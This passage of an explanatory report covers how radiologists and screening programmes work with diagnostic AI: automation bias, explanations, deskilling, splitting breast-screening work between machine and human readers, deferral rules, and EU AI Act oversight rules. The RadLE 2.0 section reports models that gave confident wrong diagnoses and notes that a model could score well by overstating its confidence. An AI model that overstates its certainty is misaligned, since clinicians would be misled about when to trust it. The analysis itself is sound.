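For example, suppose a disease affects 10% of patients and the machine gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that is a reason for concern. But if the radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow, and the machine usually gives about 60% when such a shadow turns out to be disease, then its 30% is mildly reassuring and she should lower her estimate. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the machine's probability was between 20% and 60%, where the ideal reader would on average have lowered them.

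Even the best possible combination of radiologist and machine had an AUC of only 0.88, little better than the machine alone. About 48% of the radiologists did improve when they used the machine. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which experience and skill did not reliably predict who would benefit, but people who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people also give too little weight to advice that comes as a plain recommendation instead of a probability. They gave it more weight when they believed the machine was accurate, and less when they were confident in their own first answer.

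### Telling radiologists the score

If radiologists trust a machine too little, showing them how accurate it has been might help. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans. Biopsies had established which patients had a significant cancer. In the first round, the radiologists made a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and could then change their own. At least a month later, they learned how accurate they, the machine and the two together had been. They then read a second set of scans with the machine's answer visible from the start.

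| | Machine alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 75 patients | 69.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Second round, 100 patients | 76.0% | not tested | 69.6% |

In the first round, each radiologist disagreed with the machine on about 23 patients and changed their diagnosis for only about five of them. When they kept their own diagnosis, they were right 44% of the time. In the second round, they agreed with the machine slightly more often, but when they overruled it, they were right only 35% of the time. On the 50 patients who appeared in both rounds, their accuracy with the machine was 65.7% the first time and 64.7% the second.

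The second round added feedback and also showed radiologists the machine's answer first, so the study can't separate the two effects. Together, the changes made no clear difference. This is not very surprising, because an overall score can lead a radiologist to trust the machine more, but it doesn't show which of the machine's answers are wrong.

In the first round, a majority vote of the eight radiologists, each with the machine's help, got 73.3% of patients right, only three more patients than the machine. In the second round, the vote got one fewer right than the machine. Few hospitals could afford eight readers for each scan anyway.

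### When the machine's mark is wrong or missing

Radiologists can also trust a machine too much. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

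A missing mark can mislead as well. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it were more likely to miss the cancer than readers who didn't. Those using it seem to have taken the lack of a mark as evidence that the breast was healthy.

These results conflict less with the prostate study than they seem to. In that study's first round, the radiologists committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas the mammogram readers saw the machine's suggestion first and had just seen ten correct ones. The same reader can also make both mistakes, as the radiologists reading knee scans did.

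### Do explanations help or persuade?

An explanation helps if it makes people accept more of the machine's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones. If it makes them accept more of both, it has only persuaded them to agree with the machine more often. A study of explanations therefore has to include wrong answers, and count how often people accept those separately from how often they accept correct ones.

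Across their 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between systems that gave explanations and systems that did not. Showing the machine's confidence made no significant difference either. These averages cover very different tasks and kinds of explanation, so some explanations may help and others may do harm. But the results give a hospital little reason to expect that adding an explanation will make its doctors more accurate.

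An explanation can help people predict a machine's answers without helping them make better diagnoses. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), radiologists received explanations of how a system detected a collapsed lung and then had to predict its answers. They were right on 6 of 8 images on average, compared with 4 expected from guessing. There was also weak evidence that their predictions tended to match the system's answer even when they disagreed with it. Such predictions are useful, but a doctor also has to know whether the system's answer is correct.

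A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues comes closer to testing that. In it, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of sudden breathing failure from chest X-rays and patient records. Without a model's advice, their accuracy was 73.0%. Advice from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points when pictures highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with the pictures, a difference that could be chance. Some of the pictures highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have alerted the clinicians to the problem. Most of the harm remained, so explanations of this kind are a poor safeguard against a faulty model.

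### From rejecting 30% of alarms to rejecting 12%

Experiments like these are short, but a hospital may use the same program for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a large American health system that introduced a program for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The data cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists over twelve years, but only 62,915 of the scans and 187 of the radiologists fall in the period with the program. When the program detects a clot, it displays an orange alert and the suspicious image, and the radiologist decides whether the program is right.

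| Share of scans | Radiologist finds a clot | Radiologist finds no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Program finds a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Program finds no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists rejected about 16% of the program's positive results and about 2% of its negative ones. The rejection rate for positive results fell from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second, then stayed roughly level.

Radiologists may have learned from experience that the program was usually right. They may also have started checking it less carefully, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the question open and mention a third possibility, that hospitals and radiologists worried about liability for a missed clot. All three would reduce the number of rejected alarms. Telling them apart would require knowing which alarms were correct, and the study has no independent record of that.

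Changes in the staff and the software may explain part of the fall. While the program was in use, radiologists appeared in the data for an average of only 1.7 years, so many of those working in the later years had not been there at the start. The company also improved the display over time. Not every radiologist came to accept the program's positive results. In the year the program arrived, the 5% of radiologists who disagreed most rejected at least 65% of them. That minimum fell to 30% by the second year but was back at about 50% by the fifth. However, some radiologists read only a handful of scans, so a few positive results could make their rejection rate very high or very low.

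Later scans do little to show who was right, because a clot can form or dissolve between scans. The published percentages also imply that only about 26 of the patients scanned again within 30 days had an alarm that the radiologist had rejected. On the second scan, the radiologist and the program agreed that about 8 of these patients had a clot and about 17 did not.

The hospital could find out more by having specialists reread the images behind a random sample of each year's alarms without seeing the program's result. If radiologists had learned, they would accept more of the correct alarms while still rejecting the false ones, but if they had only become more deferential, they would accept more of both.

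The program didn't speed up diagnosis. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the program and 3.72 hours with it. Each radiologist read about twice as many of these scans a month, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see as a possible sign of a better workflow. But fewer radiologists were sharing more scans, so the increase may reflect staffing instead. Patient mortality was roughly unchanged. That is mildly reassuring, but mortality is too crude a measure to show whether individual diagnoses improved.

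Elsewhere, the effect on speed has varied with the kind of scan and how people used the machine. In the prostate study, the typical reading took 123 seconds without the machine, 145 when radiologists made their own diagnosis before seeing the machine's, and 116 when they saw the machine's from the start. That 7-second saving could be due to chance. In the chest X-ray experiment, the machine's predictions made reading about 4% slower. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite a 2024 review of many studies in which assistance cut reading time by 27%.

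### Do doctors lose the skill?

A doctor who relies on a machine every day may get worse at working without it, as Bainbridge warned about industrial operators. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that began using software to detect growths in the colon in late 2021. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in roughly the three months before and after the software was introduced.

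| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

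If the fall is real, it also matters for trials of such software. Comparing the two later groups suggests that the software raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

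The same numbers are also a reason for doubt. Software that helps people find growths should have made up for at least some loss of skill or attention, yet detection with it was still slightly below the original rate. That difference could be chance, but the doctors may also have been busier, or the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

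Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises this problem and adds that it is unclear from the study whether the date determined software use for every patient in the later group. The study also had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which is when they look for growths. Faster withdrawal could have reduced detection even if their skill was the same. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, though these were so rare that the study could have missed a modest difference.

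Even if the software caused the fall, it may not have damaged the doctors' skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over an average of nearly 28 years. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the software because they had got used to its help, which would be easier to reverse. According to Science in Poland, Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told the Polish Press Agency that the team doesn't know whether doctors see less without the software or carry out the examination differently. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less while using such software, which is consistent with a change in how doctors search.

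A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had detection software, and the researchers compared two groups of patients, 4,712 in all, matched to be similar. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived improved even in the rooms without it, while the other doctors showed no significant change there.

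*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of such software. The study also left out beginners, who may be most at risk because they could come to rely on the software before learning to search without it. The doctors in the study kept practising without help because they worked in rooms both with and without the software. Doctors who use it for every patient would not get that practice.

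Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software. A stronger test would introduce the software at some randomly chosen centres, then compare how well doctors there and at the other centres do without it. The test would need to record withdrawal times and follow trainees as well as experienced doctors.

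## How should cases be divided between machine and human readers, and what should the screen show?

Breast screening is a good task for comparing ways to divide the work because researchers have tried machines in several roles there. In Britain and much of Europe, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration. The table shows how many human readings 1,000 mammograms would need before arbitration, using proportions from a Swedish trial and a Dutch study.

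| Arrangement | What the machine does | Human readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual double reading | Nothing | 2,000 |
| Adviser | Marks suspicious spots for both readers | 2,000 |
| Sorter | Sends the riskiest 100 scans to two readers and the rest to one | 1,100 |
| Second reader | Reads every scan in place of one person | 1,000 |
| Sole reader of some scans | Decides 380 scans alone and leaves the rest to two people | 1,240 |

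### The machine on its own

How much work a machine can take over depends partly on how accurate it is alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google program on the mammograms of 115,973 women screened by five British services in 2015 and 2016. The study counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. Many of these cancers were invisible or barely visible at the first screening, so sensitivity is low for both people and the program.

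| | Program | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 65 | 55 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 9.3 | 7.5 |

For ten more recalls per 1,000 women, the program found about two more cancers, a slightly better rate than the first reader's one cancer for about every seven recalls. But the scoring was generous, because the program got credit for flagging a woman whose cancer appeared later even if it had marked the wrong spot. It flagged 25.0% of the women whose cancers appeared before their next screening, and marked the exact place in only 58.1% of the women it flagged.

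*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compared a program with the first reader at the same specificity, 97.6%, so that a difference in thresholds couldn't favour either. The program's sensitivity was 68.3% and the reader's was 68.6%. Together, the two studies suggest that a good program is about as accurate as one human reader, and perhaps somewhat better.

Even a program that accurate can flag too many women at first. When Kelly and colleagues ran the Google program at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. It ranked the scans as well as before, but its threshold, chosen on mammograms from 2016, was now too low. The team raised it after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Equipment may have contributed, since in the older data the program had flagged 10.9% of women scanned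 on a newer X-ray model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. A screening service would have to keep checking for such changes, which is hard when the mix of women varies from week to week.

### From adviser to sorter

Using the machine as an adviser changes the least. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the machine's advice and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which advice raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading time stayed at about two and a half minutes, so an adviser doesn't relieve a shortage of radiologists. Advice also exposes every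 reading to automation bias.

The best evidence for any arrangement comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which the machine both sorted the scans and advised the readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to machine-supported reading or to the usual two readers. In the machine-supported group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

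About nine in ten scans needed only one reader, and the rest needed two. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a reduction of 45%, close to the 44.2% measured in the trial.

| | With the machine | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

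The radiologists in the machine group found 29% more cancers without recalling significantly more healthy women. Studies without random assignment had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, with a third less reading. It also reports a German study of 463,094 women, in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with a machine and 5.7 without.

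### Did the machine prevent interval cancers?

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. The number of interval cancers is a stricter test of a screening programme than the number of cancers it finds, because a programme that finds more of the dangerous tumours early should leave fewer to appear later.

Before the trial, the MASAI researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so machine-supported reading would count as no worse than usual reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. Roughly 82 women in the machine-supported group and 93 in the usual-reading group had an interval cancer. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so machine-supported reading met this standard. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial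 is compatible with a fall of 35%, no change or a rise of 18%.

The medical news site AusDoc ran the headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the same 12% but correctly calls it non-significant. The machine group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptions, not as tests of whether the machine made a difference.

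The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening rather than the drop of 0.2 in interval cancers. The trial's sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the machine group, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed cancer in about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the machine group and 6.8 in the other, though two large random groups should have about the same number of cancers. Finding any of the extra cancers raises sensitivity. Some would presumably have come to light at a later screening, so the machine helped to find them early. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment, a problem called overdiagnosis.

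The expert panel sees a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble can also fit that description. Later screening rounds could help settle this. If the machine mainly led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should find fewer cancers in its group in the next round.

Sorting also changes how often each reader sees a cancer. Suppose 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer and the riskiest tenth of the scans contains 90% of the cancers. This is realistic, since 92.7% of the cancers found at screening in the Norwegian sample had the top score. Then one high-risk scan in 22 shows a cancer, compared with one in 1,800 of the rest. Because of the prevalence effect, a lone reader would probably miss a larger share of the cancers among the low-risk scans, but those scans contain few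 cancers. The two people reading the high-risk scans know that they should look hard.

### A machine as second reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a study in Stockholm, two radiologists and a program read the same women's mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists did not see the program's result. One radiologist and the program together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% interval from no gain to 9% more. The program alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more.

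Much then depends on how people settle disagreements. Kelly and colleagues calculated that using the Google program as second reader would increase detection by 17.7%, but they counted a cancer as found if either reader flagged it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) included arbitration, using mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it.

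| Share flagged for recall | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and program, before | Person and program, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the program and a person together flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as two people did, but most of that advantage disappeared after arbitration. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the program and 48.0% without it, which shows that the program was no worse but not that it was better.

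The published percentages imply that, in the arrangement with the program, arbitration cleared about 3,900 healthy women and about 117 who had a cancer or later developed one. The readers were therefore right about 97% of the time when they cancelled a recall. That is excellent by the usual count, but the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. A needless recall causes worry and more tests, while a missed cancer can delay diagnosis by years.

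Warren and colleagues looked more closely at 93 women with cancer whom the program had flagged and the readers had cleared. Experts knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36 of those 84, the program had marked only other places, so the readers were right to dismiss its marks. In 44, it had marked the cancer correctly, though in 20 of these it had also marked other places. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the program had marked only one. More accurate marks might therefore help readers catch some of these cancers, but in many cases the readers rejected a mark that was in the right place.

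The program reduced the number of ordinary readings by 46% and increased the number of arbitrations by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the total time still falls by about 40%. The time saved depends on local arbitration rules. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every recall.

A large British trial, EDITH, will compare sorting and second reading with current practice. Recruitment has begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites, and the organisers plan to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025), all the women at a clinic on a given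 day are randomly assigned to the same one of three groups: two human readers, one human reader followed by a machine, or a machine that sorts scans for one or two human readers. In the sorting group, scans with a very high score always go to arbitration.

EDITH's organisers aim to detect at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, a target based on MASAI, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Results on interval cancers will take longer because they require more than three years of follow-up.

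### Scans that no person reads

At least one person looks at every scan in both MASAI and EDITH. Letting a program clear some scans alone could save more work. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, a 2026 editorial, describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. If radiologists had read only the scans that a program rated high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

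A more cautious plan would leave only the scans with the very lowest scores to the machine. In the earlier Norwegian sample, 26 of the 1,254 cancers had the lowest score. Radiologists had missed 23 of those 26, so leaving such scans to the machine would have missed 3 of the 949 cancers that radiologists found.

A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tried a different rule, in which the program alone decides "healthy" or "recall" whenever its estimated uncertainty is low. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the program gives each scan a probability of cancer and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The best measure of uncertainty was entropy, calculated from the program's average score for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which equals 1 when p is 50%, about 0.29 at 95% and 0 at 100%.

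Verboom and colleagues used half of 41,469 old examinations to choose the thresholds and the other half to test the rule:

| | Hybrid reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that people read | 61.9% | 100% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The program's AUC was 0.96 on the scans where its predictions were certain and 0.87 on the others. Only one cancer that the radiologists had found would have been missed because of a certain but wrong prediction, and the original two readers had disagreed about that scan.

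Verboom told AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on the scans where the program was unsure (Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). Some of these scans are therefore hard for everyone, and handing them to people helps less than it would if people found them easy. The rule can still save work by removing the scans that don't need two people to read them. The medical news site AJMC quotes the team's conclusion that the rule works even with a program less accurate than a single radiologist.

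All of these results come from old scans that people had read in the ordinary way. In real use, radiologists would see only the uncertain ones, and their error rates might change. The machine alone would decide 19% of the recalls, although most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Keeping radiologists involved may also save money. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimates that a machine working alone might find more cancers than one working with radiologists, but would cost more.

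### A rule for passing cases on

The Dutch program uses a form of deferral. It passes on a case when its own uncertainty is high, but the best rule also considers how well the person would do. If x stands for everything the machine can observe about a case, it should pass the case on when:

P(person right, given x) − P(machine right, given x) > c

Here c is the penalty for asking a human, measured in the same units as accuracy. At c = 0.05, human readings are worthwhile if they prevent at least one mistake in every 20 cases.

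In this made-up example, the machine is more accurate overall, with 901 of 1,000 scans right compared with the radiologist's 892:

| Kind of scan | Scans | Machine right | Radiologist right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| Dense breast tissue | 200 | 82% | 85% | +3 points |
| After breast surgery | 100 | 65% | 85% | +20 points |

With c at 5 points, the machine should pass only the 100 scans taken after surgery to the human reader. The number of correct readings then rises to 921, even though the human is less accurate overall. Passing on the 200 scans with dense tissue as well would raise it to 927, but that gain is only 3 points on those scans, which is less than c.

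Now suppose the radiologist also finds the scans after surgery difficult and gets only 68% of them right. The radiologist's advantage shrinks to 3 points, so the machine should keep these scans even when its confidence is low. A rule based only on the machine's confidence would send them to the radiologist for almost no benefit.

In screening, a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall, so a hospital would have to divide cases by expected harm instead of accuracy. It also needs records of how well its own readers do on each kind of scan. Those records can go out of date once the hospital starts dividing cases this way, because its readers then see a different mix of scans.

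A developer can also train the machine together with the rule that decides which cases to pass on, so that training focuses on the cases the machine will keep. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues proved that finding a good pair is NP-hard, even when both parts are simple linear formulas and some pair would make no mistakes, so no known method can solve every large instance of the problem in a reasonable time.

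The same team gave an exact method for problems of moderate size and a faster approximate method that did well in tests. Their proof concerns the worst case, so a hospital may still find a useful rule. Verboom and colleagues avoided the difficulty by adjusting only the thresholds of a finished program.

### Do general-purpose models know when to hand over?

Screening programs are used to answer one question, whereas a general-purpose model that reads any kind of scan has to identify the cases it can't read reliably across a much wider range. Current models are not good at this.

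*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) first tested such models on 50 difficult cases. Four radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees averaged 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% by November 2025.

These scores don't show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. The second version, RadLE 2.0, therefore requires a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each diagnosis and also accepts "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* covers the results for 16 models on 200 cases. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses as many if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible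 2,000, and the best model scored 758.

The maximum is 10 points a case. A model that always answered with full confidence and was right 45% of the time would earn 900 points and lose 1,100, so it would score higher by answering no cases. Several models would have scored much higher by answering less often. Open-weight models and those built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

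Different models came first on different measures. Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy, almost level with the radiologists, and Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing over cases to human readers. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone would therefore not get the one that is best at handing over cases.

The scoring is still lenient by medical standards. A fully confident answer gains points on average whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and few doctors would treat a patient on those odds. If the middle confidence levels also add as many points for a right answer as they subtract for a wrong one, a model that is 60% sure scores best by claiming to be certain, so it could do well on the main score while overstating its confidence.

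Good calibration on one task, such as spotting AI-generated portraits, may not carry over to another. In RadLE 2.0, several leading models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

When a person reads a scan with a machine's help, the screen can hide the machine's answer until the person has recorded their own. This gives the hospital two independent opinions, which it could average, as researchers did with judgements of faces. The machine's answer is also less likely to influence where the reader looks.

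In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of animals. Some saw the machine's findings from the start, and others had to give a provisional answer before seeing them. Those who answered first agreed with the machine less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down, but in the prostate study, radiologists took longer when they made their own diagnosis first.

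Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for pictured meals with a machine's advice. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or click to see it. People were less likely to accept wrong advice with these designs than when the advice appeared immediately with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong advice, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

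Answering first therefore helps readers who trust a machine too much. It could harm readers who already overrule the machine too often, as the radiologists in the knee study did. A hospital should find out which mistake its readers make before choosing the order.

### Showing doubt or a short list

Displaying the machine's confidence on screen has brought no clear benefit across many experiments, although the endoscopists made good use of their machine's flickering diagnosis. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found a likely reason in 2020. In their experiment, confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the machine, but the final decisions were no more accurate, because people had too little knowledge that the machine lacked. Displayed confidence can also mislead when a model is often confident but wrong, as in RadLE 2.0.

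Written explanations carry a similar risk. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study in which good explanations from a language model led readers to accept more correct advice but could also make them rely on wrong advice. Expertise seemed to protect readers somewhat.

Another option is to show a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer. A method called conformal prediction can set the length of the list. Developers run the model on, say, 1,000 cases with known answers and find the score that the correct diagnosis reaches in 950 of them. For a new patient, the screen lists every diagnosis with at least that score. The list will include the right one about 95% of the time, as long as new patients resemble the earlier ones. The list gets longer as the model's uncertainty increases.

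In 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people did better with lists of possible answers that varied in length than with fixed-length lists that were equally likely to include the right answer. The same year, Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez reported an experiment in which 2,751 people labelled distorted photographs with the help of a list. Those who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could also pick something else.

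That result is hard to apply in medicine. A doctor who has to choose from the list will be wrong whenever the right diagnosis isn't on it, and few hospitals would accept such a rule. But the experiment suggests that letting doctors depart from the list would lose some of the benefit. A list is also of little use for a yes-or-no question, because one that contains both "recall" and "don't recall" leaves the whole decision to the doctor.

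### Keeping the machine quiet

The screen can also leave out advice that is likely to do harm. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the machine's intermediate probabilities misled radiologists, and hiding them might have kept the gains without the losses. The researchers concluded, more drastically, that unless radiologists learn to use the predictions better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the machine alone.

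Gali Noti and Yiling Chen tested a program that advised people on decisions about releasing defendants before trial, but only when it predicted that the advice would help. People made better decisions with this selective advice than when they always received advice, and they responded to it more favourably. The task involved no images, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to radiology.

The software in the German screening study worked in a similar way. It issued a warning only if a radiologist had judged a scan normal and the software had rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist could then look again at the marked spot.

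When the software shows no result, readers may take that as a sign that the scan is healthy, as they did when older software failed to mark a cancer. The screen should therefore distinguish "nothing found" from "no advice given".

A hospital could also withhold the machine's advice on a small random sample of scans, to measure how well its readers do without it and to give them practice. But if the machine helps, some patients will lose that benefit. Suppose a programme that screens 100,000 women a year sends 5% of the scans to two people without a machine. At MASAI's detection rates, it would find about seven fewer cancers at screening each year.

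## What do law and professional norms ask of the person in charge?

In many countries, the law determines whether a doctor has to read a screening scan, what the software's maker must prove and who is responsible for a missed cancer. A screening service therefore can't choose an arrangement solely because it finds the most cancers for the least reading. Police forces and carmakers face similar rules, though these differ a good deal in what they require of the person in charge.

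### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rule on human oversight. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and the systems police use to identify people. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a company must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

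- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, describes authority as the one most often missing. If a manager reviews every override as an exception, the overseer doesn't really have authority.

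Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but its wording is weak. The overseer only has to be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and someone who is aware of it can still accept a wrong answer. The article also covers relying on a machine too much but not relying on it too little, which was the main problem for the radiologists reading knee scans. A radiologist who rejected most of a good program's correct advice would still have all five abilities on the article's list.

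Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone from a distance, usually by comparing their face with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The reason given in the recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences.

A second check helps less than you would expect from multiplying the two error rates. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 30% of look-alikes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 9%. But people tend to fail on the same pictures. Researchers have measured an error consistency of 0.33 between two people classifying the same pictures, and at that level both officers would confirm about 16%. The figure would probably be higher if the second officer could see the first one's verdict, so the word "separately"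 matters.

However, EU or national law can drop the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The protection a suspect gets will therefore depend on the country, even though a wrong match in these fields can cost someone their freedom.

### A duty that doesn't apply yet

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need for compliance were not ready.

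| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as remote face identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
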